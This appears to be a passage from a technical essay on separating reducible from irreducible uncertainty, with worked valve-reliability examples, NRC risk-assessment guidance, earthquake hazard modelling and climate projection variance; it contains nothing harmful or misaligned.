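| 100 | $100,000 | 25% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 900 | $900,000 | 45% | 0.9% | 81% |
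| No limit | No limit | 50% | 1% | 90% |

For 100 demands, the first 25 tests cost $2,500 for each percentage point of variance removed. Going from 100 to 900 tests costs $40,000 per point. A deadline can also limit testing before the budget does. If the rig can run ten tests a week and the decision is four weeks away, the analyst can run only 40 tests, which would remove 14 percent of the variance, and a budget above $40,000 would not buy any more.

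Percentages of variance also make the improvement look larger than percentages of the typical forecasting error, which is measured as a standard deviation. Before any tests, the standard deviation of *Y* is 1.40 failures. After 900 tests, the typical error is about 1.04 failures, so spending $900,000 removes 45 percent of the variance but only 26 percent of the error.

The ceiling for *m* demands is *m* / (*m* + 100). It rises with *m* because chance failures average out over many demands, while the unknown *p* affects every demand in the same direction. Nuclear analysts use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for the similar dependence between components that share an unknown probability. The false-alarm detector example also concerns a single trial, and long testing would remove only 1.4 percent of the uncertainty about tomorrow. How reducible the uncertainty about a valve is depends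 on how many demands the question covers.

For the explosive valve, with its 3 failures in 713 trials, Beta(3, 710) could describe the analyst's beliefs about the failure probability. Another 2,000 trials would remove about 9 percent of the variance in the number of failures over the next 100 demands. If the agency withdraws its money, those trials are no longer feasible and the share drops to zero.

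### Data from the wrong source

The set *A* can matter more than the budget. Suppose failure probabilities vary between plants according to a Beta(1, 99) distribution that the analyst knows exactly, and the analyst's own plant is one draw from it. Records from other plants then leave beliefs about this plant's *p* unchanged. An analyst with access only to those records removes none of the uncertainty, however many they buy, whereas 25 tests of the plant's own valve still remove 10 percent.

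This result depends on the spread being known. If the analyst thought Beta(1, 99) and Beta(3, 97) equally likely, with means of 1 and 3 percent, then records from enough other plants would show which is right and remove about a third of the variance of *p*. Removing the rest would still require tests on the plant's own valve.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme example of data from the wrong source. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one setting, every observation is a coin toss unrelated to the bit. In another, an observation shows the bit. Someone predicting an outcome in the second setting is uncertain only because they do not know the bit. Unlimited data from the first setting would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single observation from the second would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible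 depends on both the uncertainty and the "acquisition class", the set of permitted plans for collecting data.

Acquisition classes behave much like the feasible studies defined above. Allowing more plans can never increase the irreducible part of the uncertainty. But Young measures uncertainty by entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) instead of variance. Young also lets each plan gather any number of observations, so the definition accounts for which data the analyst can access but sets no budget or deadline. Young shows why a budget matters when useful records are rare. If only a small fraction of records comes from the informative setting, the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. For example, if one record in 10,000 concerned the analyst's own plant, a random sample of 900 records would include none from that plant about nine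 times out of ten.

### Expected and actual reductions

The share is an average over possible results, and a particular result can leave the analyst more uncertain than before. If the analyst tests the Beta(1, 99) valve once and it fails, beliefs about *p* become Beta(2, 99) and the variance of *p* rises by 94 percent. If the test succeeds, the variance falls by 2 percent. Failure has a probability of only 1 percent, so the variance falls by about 1 percent on average.

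A longer study can also increase the variance of *p*. With 100 tests, the analyst expects to remove half the variance. There is about an even chance of seeing no failures, which would remove three-quarters of it, and about a 6 percent chance of seeing four or more, which would increase it. The analyst would still learn something valuable from four or more failures, because they would show that the valve is probably much worse than expected, but a research manager who judged studies by whether the error bars shrank would count the study as a failure.

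Young points to a different way that data can seem to add uncertainty. If a sensor shows only whether two independent random bits match, learning the first bit does not help predict the second before the sensor reading, but reveals it completely afterwards. On the usual entropy measure, the reading has created epistemic uncertainty, because all the uncertainty about the second bit was aleatory before the reading and is epistemic after it.

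The total has not changed, however, since the second bit is as hard to guess as before. The feasibly reducible share counts only reductions in the total, so the reading alone neither raises nor lowers it, and learning the first bit alone doesn't either. If an analyst can do both, the share is 100 percent. A funding committee that assessed the two studies separately would reject both, so the definition has to allow combinations of studies.

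### When a study is worth its price

Removing variance is useful to a decision-maker only if it might lead to a better decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from choosing after seeing the data rather than before. A study is worth running if this value exceeds its cost.

Suppose each failure of the valve costs the plant $200,000. The plant expects one failure over the next 100 demands, so keeping the valve has an expected cost of $200,000. A proven design that never fails would cost $210,000, so without more data the plant should keep the valve. If it runs 25 tests, there is an 80 percent chance of no failures, in which case it would expect 0.8 failures over the 100 demands and still keep the valve. If the tests produce one or more failures, it would expect at least 1.6 failures over the 100 demands, costing at least $320,000, and should switch. Averaged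 over all possible test results, being able to switch saves about $30,000, slightly more than the tests' $25,000 price.

Now suppose the only alternative is to rebuild the whole line for $5 million. Even if all 25 tests failed, the plant would expect about 21 failures, at a cost of $4.2 million, and would still keep the valve. The tests would still remove 10 percent of the variance, but they would be worth nothing because no result could change the decision.

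A study can also be valuable even if it removes hardly any variance. Suppose the valve will face only one demand, a failure would cost $20 million, and the proven design again costs $210,000. The expected costs are the same as in the first case for every possible test result, so the 25 tests are again worth about $30,000. But they remove only 0.2 percent of the variance, because *Y* is now a single uncertain event.

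Variance reduction equals the value of information when a forecast must be a single number and the loss is the squared error, because the best forecast is then the mean and its expected loss is the variance. This is a special case of the loss-based measure in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Under exact Bayesian updating, the expected reduction in the loss-based measure is what decision theorists have long called the expected value of sample information. The feasibly reducible share, which always uses variance, is suited to comparing studies when the decision is unknown or when many people will use the forecast for different purposes. For a single decision with known losses, an analyst should calculate the value of information instead.

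### Future changes in the estimate

How much a study could change the estimate can also matter to people who don't plan to fund the study. In 1997 a panel of the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed the standard procedure for estimating earthquake hazard. Engineers often design for the mean hazard, the average over everything the analysts are unsure of. Some had concluded that decisions should use the mean alone, because the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the mean does not.

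The panel thought this was not quite right. *Treatment of Uncertainty* draws on a 1995 study by Veneziano to separate two situations. If the mean hazard will stay constant during the life of a project, for instance because little new information is likely, the decision should depend only on the present mean. If the mean might change, the decision should account for the possible changes. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the part that "might be explained in the future" and so change the mean, regardless of how much epistemic uncertainty there is now.

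The panel's example is retrofitting, or strengthening a finished structure. If new research raises the estimated hazard at a finished plant above the regulatory limit, the owner has to pay for expensive alterations. If the estimate falls instead, the owner gains little, having already paid for the stronger structure. Because an increase in the estimate costs the owner more than an equally large decrease saves, it can make sense to build in a margin at the start.

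The valve example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose the regulator accepts an estimated failure probability of up to 1.5 percent. Replacing the valve in a finished plant costs $1 million, while fitting a stronger valve before construction costs an extra $150,000. Today's estimate is 1 percent, and it will stay there if no more data will arrive, so the stronger valve isn't needed to meet the limit. If someone will run 25 tests after the plant opens, the analyst's uncertainty about *p* today is the same, but there is a 20 percent chance of at least one failure, which would raise the estimate to 1.6 percent or more. The expected cost of replacement is then about $200,000, so the stronger valve is cheaper.

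The same quantity, Var(E[*Y* | *D*]), describes both the expected reduction in variance and how far the mean is likely to move. But the feasibly reducible share depends on what the analyst could learn, and the retrofit problem depends on what people will learn. If the analyst can afford 25 tests but nobody runs them, the share is positive and the estimate doesn't change. An owner who can't afford any tests may still face a retrofit because a university published some. An owner using the formula to assess the retrofit problem should include only data that are likely to appear during the plant's life, from any source, and account for the chance that they appear.

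The panel did not recommend calculating future changes in the mean, even for critical facilities, because the analysis would be too demanding. It suggested a rough substitute, which is to show how the mean hazard differs from one expert to another. It admitted that this assumes future evidence will show one of today's experts to be right. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, their estimates may agree closely even though future evidence is likely to change the mean. For planning research, the panel thought it was enough to have limited sensitivity analyses and an idea of how much effort it would take to reduce each uncertainty substantially. An analyst can estimate the feasibly reducible share just as roughly, by comparing a few candidate studies instead of searching for the best one.

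### The machine-learning critique and its replies

Machine-learning researchers usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty by imagining that they knew the model's parameters. They call the uncertainty that would remain aleatoric and the rest epistemic. This method gives the valve's 50 percent ceiling for the next 100 demands, because *p* is the only parameter.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) argues that this difference does not directly measure how much uncertainty more data would remove, and at best estimates the reduction from infinite data. The paper instead averages the reduction over the new observations that a stated data-gathering policy might produce. Extending this average to infinite data divides uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but the paper recommends putting less weight on that division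 because nobody has infinite data. The feasibly reducible share is therefore based on finite data, with cost, a deadline and access as further limits on the policy. For a plant with $25,000, the relevant figure is 10 percent rather than 50 percent.

The critique also shows that the share can be unreliable, because an analyst who averages over future data has to simulate those data using the same beliefs that the study is supposed to improve. The paper tested this problem on simple models with 1 to 1,000 observations, where exact calculation was possible. With few observations, the predicted long-run reduction could be far from the actual one, because the models simulated future data poorly. The error shrank as data accumulated. The forecast of what a study will achieve is therefore least reliable when there is little data, which is often when people are considering a study.

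The paper goes further and recommends abandoning the aleatoric–epistemic view. It argues that researchers also want to describe how well a model predicts and how much the data vary, and that two words cannot cover so many concepts. Several papers in 2026 have responded, and they differ in how much of the old vocabulary they keep.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept that measures of uncertainty should be derived from a loss function, but object to treating a model's uncertainty and how well it matches reality as separate subjects. They calculate how badly the true distribution scores on outcomes drawn from the model's own beliefs, then average over the models that training might have produced. The result splits into three terms. Two reproduce the standard epistemic and aleatoric measures, and the third, which they call bias, is the gap between the average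 model and the truth.

The bias term represents an error that the feasibly reducible share leaves out. If the valve really fails on 5 percent of demands, an analyst who starts from Beta(1, 99) is badly wrong, but the calculated share is the same as if *p* were 1 percent. Calculating the bias generally requires knowing the truth, as Alamri and colleagues acknowledge, so the term does not help the analyst detect the error before collecting data.

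Alamri and colleagues attribute the differences between measures of uncertainty to the choice of loss. For a single demand on the Beta(1, 99) valve, learning *p* would remove 1 percent of the variance but about 7.5 percent of the entropy. Both figures are correct. Entropy is the expected loss for someone who forecasts with probabilities and is penalized heavily when an event they called nearly impossible happens, so it gives more weight than variance does to distinguishing a small probability from a tiny one. A report that gives a reducible share should therefore name the measure.

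Other researchers defend the two categories by making them relative to the information available. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, credit this position to Sale and colleagues and apply it to language models. Uncertainty that is irreducible given the user's first words may disappear once the user clarifies them, so Vashurin and colleagues separate out the expected reduction in uncertainty from clarifying the question. This is close to the feasibly reducible share when the only permitted study is asking the user.

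They tested whether the new measure could pick out ambiguous questions in a set of 1,971. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With one of the small Gemma language models, the new measure scored 0.66, while the ordinary aleatoric measure scored 0.50. On a second set, where the ambiguous questions were damaged versions of clear ones, the gap was much smaller, at 0.78 against 0.74. The results give some support to measuring what a particular action would achieve, but they don't show whether the predicted reductions in uncertainty were accurate.

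### Dependence on a prior, a model and a list of possibilities

The share depends heavily on the prior, meaning what the analyst believes before the study. Three analysts might all estimate the valve's failure probability at 1 percent but hold that estimate with different confidence. For the next 100 demands, 100 tests would remove these shares of the variance:

| Prior | Comparable to a record of | Share removed by 100 tests |
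|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10 trials | 83% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 100 trials | 25% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1,000 trials | 0.8% |

An overconfident analyst will therefore conclude that further study is nearly useless. The calculation can't correct this error because it takes the analyst's confidence as given. Reporting the share of uncertainty the study would remove under several defensible priors would at least show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

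Engineers who distrust priors sometimes use intervals instead, specifying only upper and lower limits for each probability. Li and colleagues consider such methods useful when data are scarce, but note that they have no built-in way to incorporate new data. An interval of 0.1 to 5 percent for the valve's failure probability does not determine how likely 100 tests are to produce no failures, so it cannot be used to calculate the expected reduction in uncertainty. Bayesian models with one layer for chance and another for belief about the parameters can be used for this calculation, but they require the analyst to supply the prior that intervals avoid.

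The model also limits how much uncertainty a study can remove. In the valve example, half the variance cannot be removed because the model treats every demand as an independent trial with the same *p*, and because the studies only count failures. An inspector who measured corrosion before each demand might predict some of the failures that are random under the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a machine-learning paper, bases a spending rule on this idea, which is to collect more labelled examples if epistemic uncertainty dominates and to consider measuring more features of each example if aleatoric uncertainty dominates. Calculating the reducible share with the simple model would give a plant no reason to pay for corrosion measurements, because the model does not link corrosion to failure.

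Some possibilities are missing from every model the analyst has considered. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about quantities inside the analyst's frame, which leaves out doubts about whether the frame is right. The variances in the formula have the same limit. If a flood could disable the valve and nobody has thought of it, the flood adds nothing to Var(*Y*) or to the expected reduction. So 100 tests on a dry rig would have the same calculated share, 25 percent, whether or not the real valve sat below the flood line. A calculated share could even be close to 100 percent while the largest risk is missing from it. An analyst could reserve some probability for an "other" category, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed. But to calculate a share, the analyst would also need to specify how likely each study is to uncover the missing possibility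 and how the estimate would then change.

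## How nuclear risk assessment guides draw the line

The share of uncertainty that data collection could feasibly reduce depends on a budget, a deadline and access to data, but nuclear analysts in the United States label uncertainty without considering any of these. NUREG-1855, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance on uncertainty, was first published in 2009 for plant owners who use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to support a request to the NRC, such as permission to change a plant's design. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) revised it in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* to explain more clearly what owners should do about uncertainty and how NRC staff take it into account.

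### Definitions without cost or time limits

Drouin and colleagues call uncertainty aleatory if it comes from the randomness of events and more knowledge of the modelled system could not reduce it. They instead define epistemic uncertainty by its source, a lack of knowledge, as the NRC's glossary does, and do not require that anyone be able to obtain that knowledge. Neither definition mentions cost, time or access.

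A plant analyst's uncertainty about the explosive valve's failure probability is therefore epistemic, even if the analyst has no test rig and must report within a month. It is still epistemic if an agency withdraws the money for another 2,000 trials.

Other engineering sources also leave out cost. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015), a paper on the failure of reactor piping, describes epistemic uncertainty as ignorance that further measurement or study "may" reduce, but doesn't say who would do the study or what it would cost. According to Bensi and colleagues, a NASA procedures guide calls the two kinds of uncertainty "inherent uncertainty" and "model error", terms that refer to where the uncertainty comes from.

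Spaceflight also shows why a deadline is a poor test of whether uncertainty is epistemic. *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs*, a paper on NASA's risk assessments, treats epistemic uncertainty as most important for rockets with subsystems that have never flown. Flights would provide the most direct data on such a subsystem, but none can take place before the decision to launch it for the first time. A definition that required useful flight data by then would exclude the uncertainty that concerns the analysts most.

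In NUREG-1855, Drouin and colleagues treat limited resources as a cause of epistemic uncertainty. They note that a plant may lack the resources to build a complete model, and may therefore leave out some contributors to risk, such as fires caused by an earthquake. They classify the resulting uncertainty as epistemic, calling it model uncertainty in one place and completeness uncertainty in another, and state that it adds nothing to aleatory uncertainty. Bensi and colleagues likewise include resource limits among the influences on PRA modelling, which they associate with epistemic uncertainty. Under NUREG-1855, a shortage of money can therefore only add to epistemic uncertainty, whereas under a budget-based definition it can turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty.

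One rule in NUREG-1855 does depend on what analysts could do. Drouin and colleagues generally do not count assumptions about a PRA's level of detail as model uncertainty, because the detail "could be enhanced, if necessary". For example, an analyst might assume that the main feedwater system, which supplies cooling water in normal operation, never helps after a disturbance. The analyst knows how the system works and could add it to the fault trees. By contrast, experts disagree about how much a reactor coolant pump's seals would leak if they lost cooling, and a more detailed fault tree would not settle the disagreement.

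This is nearly the reverse of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's pragmatic view, in which an uncertainty is epistemic because the modeller sees a way to reduce it. Here, being able to improve the model is a reason to take an assumption off the list of model uncertainties. The two approaches are easier to reconcile if we separate knowledge that nobody has from knowledge that the analyst has not yet used. Adding the feedwater system to the model takes an engineer's time but perhaps no new observations, so it would not count as a feasible study, which has to collect data. An owner could still spend the same money on modelling or on a study, and a comparison that covered only data collection might miss the cheaper improvement.

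### How analysts treat parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The event trees and fault trees of a PRA already represent chance, so Drouin and colleagues say little more about aleatory uncertainty. They concentrate on the three types of epistemic uncertainty and recommend a different treatment for each.

For parameter uncertainty, the analyst gives each failure rate or probability a distribution. A computer draws one value from every distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution for the core damage frequency. According to NRC slides, analysts do not use statistical confidence intervals because they cannot carry such intervals through the model, and because the intervals leave out any information that does not come from data, such as an engineer's judgement.

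How much work an analyst puts into describing uncertainty depends on what the PRA is for, but the amount of work doesn't affect whether the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The industry standard has three "capability categories". In the lowest, the analyst may give a single estimate and a range for each input, or just discuss the range in words. In the middle one, each significant input needs a distribution. For accidents that start inside the plant's own systems, an input is significant if it contributes to more than 0.5 percent of the risk, or if its certain failure would more than double the risk. In the highest category, every input needs a distribution.

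The NRC usually compares the mean of the final distribution with its acceptance guideline. A 1997 NRC staff paper, cited by Drouin and colleagues, reported that the mean in a typical PRA falls at about the 70th to 80th percentile, because a small chance of a very high accident frequency pulls it up. Using the mean therefore partly accounts for parameter uncertainty, although it does not show how wide the distribution is.

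To assess model uncertainty, analysts normally choose one model and rerun the calculation with credible alternatives. If an alternative could push the result past an acceptance guideline, Drouin and colleagues call the uncertainty "key" to the decision. Analysts can avoid most of this work by adopting a consensus model, which is one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. But expert agreement adds no new data, and a consensus model of pump seals could still be wrong.

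Experiments can sometimes show how wrong a model is. In a case from the NRC lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, Siu and colleagues compared a formula for how fast fire spreads along electrical cables with experimental results. Their median estimate was that the true speed is about 15 times the predicted speed, with a 90 percent range from about 4 to 57 times. The NRC comments that a bias like this shows the need for a better model. An analyst who varied only the formula's inputs within plausible limits might never have found the bias.

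The boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is also unclear. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that changing a parameter's value can amount to a subtle change in the model's form. They distinguish the two mainly because analysts treat them differently.

How an analyst treats completeness uncertainty depends on whether they know what is missing. If a PRA leaves out a known hazard, the owner can add it or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that it hardly matters. That calculation has to cover the whole range of possibilities. If a PRA omitted pipe breaks, for example, analyzing only breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide would not be enough, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. The owner can also narrow the request. If the PRA does not cover fires, the owner can leave all the equipment that protects against them unchanged. The decision then no longer depends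 on the missing knowledge about fires, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. For hazards that nobody has thought of, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

These treatments are ways to make a decision with the knowledge already available. At a 2007 meeting on the draft, Gareth Parry, one of its main authors, told the NRC's safety advisers that uncertainties are "really only important when you actually try to use the results" (NRC, *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Meeting*, 2007). George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, agreed that otherwise the analysis is "just an exercise".

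### What failure records can and cannot narrow

The NRC lecture's industry-wide figures from 2015 show how the amount of data affects parameter uncertainty. The ranges in this table assume a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point with about the weight of one trial. The middle row covers the generators listed for station blackout, meaning the loss of both grid power and the usual emergency supply.

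| Component | Failures | Trials | Failures per trial | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive valves | 3 | 713 | 0.42% | 0.15% to 1.0% |
| Station blackout generators | 12 | 419 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 4.5% |
| Emergency diesel generators | 214 | 75,452 | 0.28% | 0.25% to 0.32% |

The top of the valves' range is more than six times the bottom, while the emergency generators' range is narrow enough that few decisions would depend on where the true value lies within it. Relative precision depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of trials, so the blackout generators have a narrower range than the valves, relative to the estimate, despite fewer trials. Matching the emergency generators' precision would take about 214 valve failures, which at the present failure rate means about 51,000 trials, or 71 times as many as the industry has recorded.

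The blackout generators also show how pooling can mislead. If an analyst combined their record with that of the emergency generators, the result would be 226 failures in 75,871 trials, a rate of 0.30 percent with a standard error of only 7 percent of the estimate. That rate would be too low for the blackout generators by a factor of nearly ten. More records from the emergency generators would reduce the standard error further without making the rate any more accurate for the blackout generators.

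A similar error is possible with pumps. In data from the same lecture, pumps that normally run all the time failed 225 times in 59.6 million hours, or about once in 265,000 hours. Standby pumps in their first hour of operation failed 48 times in 437,647 hours, or about once in 9,100 hours. Tens of millions of hours of records on pumps that normally run all the time would be little help to an analyst who needed to know whether a standby pump would keep running after it started.

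These differences are visible because the NRC keeps separate counts, but differences between plants within one row of the table are harder to see. Suppose one plant's emergency generator fails on 1 percent of starts, about 3.5 times the industry average. With monthly tests, 100 starts take more than eight years, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of them fails. For an average generator, that chance is 75 percent. Eight years of perfect tests would therefore be only weak evidence that the plant's generator was as good as the average, and an analyst with a decision due in a month would have to rely mostly on the industry figure.

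Drouin and colleagues allow analysts to use such generic data when a plant's own records are too few or too poor, and new reactors have no records. For components that no nuclear plant has used, analysts may turn to other industries and to expert judgement. These sources give them a distribution for the model, but it should be wide if they doubt that the other equipment or conditions are similar. The narrow range in the industry record describes the average generator, so an analyst who copied it would understate the uncertainty about the plant's own generator.

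More records also don't help if nobody can tell what they mean. Drouin and colleagues note that maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped a component from doing its job in an accident. If one of the 3 valve failures were doubtful in this way, the estimate would be either 0.42 or 0.28 percent, depending on whether that case counted as a failure. Collecting another thousand equally vague records would leave the same doubt, and having an engineer examine each fault might help more.

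### One weld or any weld

In the NRC's example of the cracked weld, whether uncertainty about the metal's copper content is aleatory or epistemic depends on the question. It is aleatory for a weld picked at random but epistemic for one particular weld, where the copper content is "knowable (in principle)".

Suppose that 10 percent of a plant's welds have a high copper content and a 20 percent chance of cracking within twenty years, while the others have a 1 percent chance. A weld picked at random then has a probability of cracking of

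0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029

An engineer who knows nothing about the copper content of a particular weld should also use 2.9 percent for that weld. Measuring its copper content would change the 2.9 percent to either 20 percent or 1 percent, and would remove about 12 percent of the variance on average. The measurement would not improve a prediction about another weld picked at random, because the engineer already knows how common high-copper welds are.

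Suppose the weld lies behind shielding and nobody can reach it before the decision. Under the NRC's approach, uncertainty about its copper content is still epistemic, but none of that uncertainty is feasibly reducible unless another source, such as the manufacturer's records, would reveal the composition.

The NRC teaches that the distinction depends on the analyst's "model of the world". It depends on that model even more in simulations that contain no random events. PNNL notes in its report on nuclear safety margins that such simulations are largely deterministic models of physics and engineering, with uncertainty in many of their inputs. The usual PRA classification may not fully apply to them. A fault tree models a component's failure as a random event. A simulation might instead use the component's temperature, pressure and strength to calculate whether it fails, so the analyst has to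 decide whether each unknown input varies by chance or has a fixed value.

### A more detailed model of earthquakes

The 1997 panel that reviewed the standard procedure for earthquake hazard found that changing the model can greatly increase epistemic uncertainty without any change in what people know. *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two models for a site in the eastern United States. The simple one treats earthquakes as random and equally likely anywhere within a source region and at any time. The detailed one contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, size and state of stress. Because scientists know so little about those faults, the mean hazard is about the same in both models. But the detailed model has much more epistemic uncertainty, because it represents much of what the simple model treats as chance as unknown facts about faults.

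As a much simplified example, suppose the simple model puts the rate of damaging earthquakes at 1 in 1,000 per year. In the detailed model, there is a 10 percent chance that an active fault near the site produces such earthquakes at a rate of 1 in 100 per year, and a 90 percent chance that none occur. The mean rate is 1 in 1,000 in both models. In the simple model, the median and the 95th percentile are also 1 in 1,000, because the rate is not in doubt. In the detailed model, the median is zero and the 95th percentile is 1 in 100.

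A regulator who used the median would therefore find the site perfectly safe under the detailed model, while one who used the 95th percentile would find it ten times as dangerous as under the simple model. Only the mean would be the same under both models. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous in earthquake work unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. It also wanted analysts to explain their choice of model if the split between the two kinds of uncertainty would affect a decision.

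Engineers disagree about whether to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in calculations. Muramatsu, Himi and Amagasa proposed doing so in Japanese studies of radioactive releases, partly because treating the two together might overestimate the uncertainty. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that separation can mislead readers about the upper and lower bounds of an estimated probability. The earthquake illustration supports this warning. Its bounds of zero and 1 in 100 depend on how much of the uncertainty the analyst assigned to unknown faults, so reading them as the limits of what could be true would mean trusting the model too much.

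The share of uncertainty that feasible data collection could reduce also depends on the choice of model, as it did for corrosion measurements on the valve. With the detailed model, a survey that settled whether the fault was active would remove about 31 percent of the variance in the number of damaging earthquakes over fifty years. The simple model doesn't include faults, so the same survey would appear to remove none of the variance.

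### Two valves with one unknown probability

In the earlier example of two explosive valves, shared ignorance raised the system's failure probability by a third. With less data, the effect is larger. Suppose that two valves of the same type share a failure probability *p*, and that the analyst's beliefs about it follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution from the single-valve calculation. If one failure does not cause the other, the probability that both fail is the average of *p*²:

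E[*p*²] = (E[*p*])² + Var(*p*) = 0.0001 + 0.000098 = 0.000198

If the analyst instead draws a separate value of *p* for each valve, the variance term disappears and the answer is 0.0001, which makes the system look about twice as safe as it should. The error grows with the number of valves. For three valves, the correct figure is 5.8 in a million, but separate draws give 1 in a million.

Drouin and colleagues illustrate this state-of-knowledge correlation with two motor-operated valves, using figures from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. The valves have a mean failure probability of 0.0015, but the analysts' distribution for that probability is so wide that treating the valves as independent understates the system's failure probability by a factor of 2.7. It also understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50, so the analysts would be too confident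 in an estimate that is too low.

To avoid the mistake, analysts group all the components whose failure probabilities they estimated from the same data. In each run of the simulation, the computer draws one failure probability for the whole group, so a high draw makes every component in the group less reliable in that run. Components with separate data sets go into separate groups. A new plant may have many components in one group if its analysts had to estimate their failure probabilities from the same generic data. Drouin and colleagues expect the correlation to have less effect as plants collect their own data on different uses of a component.

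Shared ignorance differs from common cause failure, where several components fail for the same physical reason. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines with the same design, duty cycle and environment. Heat or dirt might disable both. That risk would remain even if engineers knew *p* exactly, whereas the state-of-knowledge correlation would disappear. The correlation arises because an engineer who doesn't know *p* would take one valve's failure as a sign that both are probably worse than expected. Drouin and colleagues require analysts to include both effects, because accounting for one does not account for the other.

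An analyst who relabelled the uncertainty about *p* as aleatory after a budget cut could lose this correlation if the computer program draws aleatory quantities separately for each component. The system's calculated failure probability would then fall from 0.000198 to 0.0001.

The error could even remove the system from the analysis. Under one of the tests that Drouin and colleagues give, a PRA may leave out the fires in a room if they would damage the core less than once in 10 million years. Suppose fires start in a room 7 times in 10,000 years and damage the core only if both valves fail. The correct result is about 1.4 core damage events in 10 million years, so the analyst has to keep the room in the model. With separate draws the result is 0.7, and the analyst could leave the room out if it also passed the other tests. Drouin and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the software, which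 normally discards combinations of failures below a set frequency before the full uncertainty calculation.

Replacing the label "aleatory" with "epistemic" is not enough to prevent the mistake, because components can also share a value that was set by chance. If two of the plant's welds came from the same batch of metal, their copper content is either high in both or low in both. The probability that both crack is then about 0.0041, nearly five times the figure for two welds from unrelated batches, even if the analyst regards the composition of batches as a matter of chance. Under either label, the analyst has to specify in the program which components share a value.

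Giving every valve in a group the same *p* is an assumption, because valves of one type may differ with age, maintenance or position in the plant. If each valve's probability were a separate draw from a known Beta(1, 99) distribution, the correct answer for two valves would be 0.0001. If the valves differ somewhat around an average that the analyst does not know, the answer lies between 0.0001 and 0.000198. The exact value depends on how much the valves vary, which records for individual valves could show. Being unable to afford those records does not justify choosing the lower figure.

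Test results would reduce the effect of shared ignorance. If 900 tests produced 9 failures, the best estimate of *p* would still be 1 percent, but the probability of both valves failing would fall to about 0.00011. If they produced 30 failures, that probability would rise to about 0.00099. Its average over all possible results would still be 0.000198, so deciding to run the tests doesn't change today's figure.

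## Climate projections: internal variability and model uncertainty

If epistemic uncertainty is what feasible data collection could reduce, then whether uncertainty from internal variability counts as epistemic depends on how far ahead climate scientists are predicting. Measurements of today's ocean can reduce some of this uncertainty for the next decade, but hardly any for the 2080s. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, can give the uncertainty about a failure rate the same label whichever year they are predicting.

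Climate scientists estimate future warming with computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and usually trace the uncertainty in the results to three sources. Internal variability consists of fluctuations that arise in the climate system without outside influence, such as a run of warm years in the Pacific. Model uncertainty is the spread between models given the same greenhouse gases and other external influences. Scenario uncertainty concerns future emissions and other human choices. One might expect research to reduce only the spread between models, since that looks like missing knowledge and internal variability looks like chance.

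### Splitting the variance of a projection

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, asked how much uncertainty future investment in climate science could remove. They used 45 projections of surface air temperature for the twenty-first century, from 15 global models each run under high, medium and low emissions scenarios.

To each run they fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, over the years 1950 to 2099. For model *m*, scenario *s* and year *t*, the curve splits the temperature into three parts:

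*X*(*m*, *s*, *t*) = *i*(*m*, *s*) + *x*(*m*, *s*, *t*) + *ε*(*m*, *s*, *t*)

Here *i* is the temperature in a reference period, usually the 1971–2000 average, *x* is the smooth change since then, and *ε* is the residual from the fitted curve. Hawkins and Sutton treat the curve as the model's response to emissions and the residual as internal variability.

Models that reproduced recent warming more closely get more weight. Observations showed about 0.25 °C of warming between the reference period and 2000, so a model that warmed by *x*ₘ over the same period gets a weight of 1 / (0.25 + |*x*ₘ − 0.25|). A model that matched the observations exactly has a weight of 4, while one that warmed by 0.5 °C has a weight of 2. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

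The three components of the variance are

*V* = average over models of the variance of *ε* across scenarios and years

*M*(*t*) = average over scenarios of the weighted variance of *x* across models

*S*(*t*) = variance across scenarios of the weighted mean of *x*

and the total is

*T*(*t*) = *V* + *M*(*t*) + *S*(*t*)

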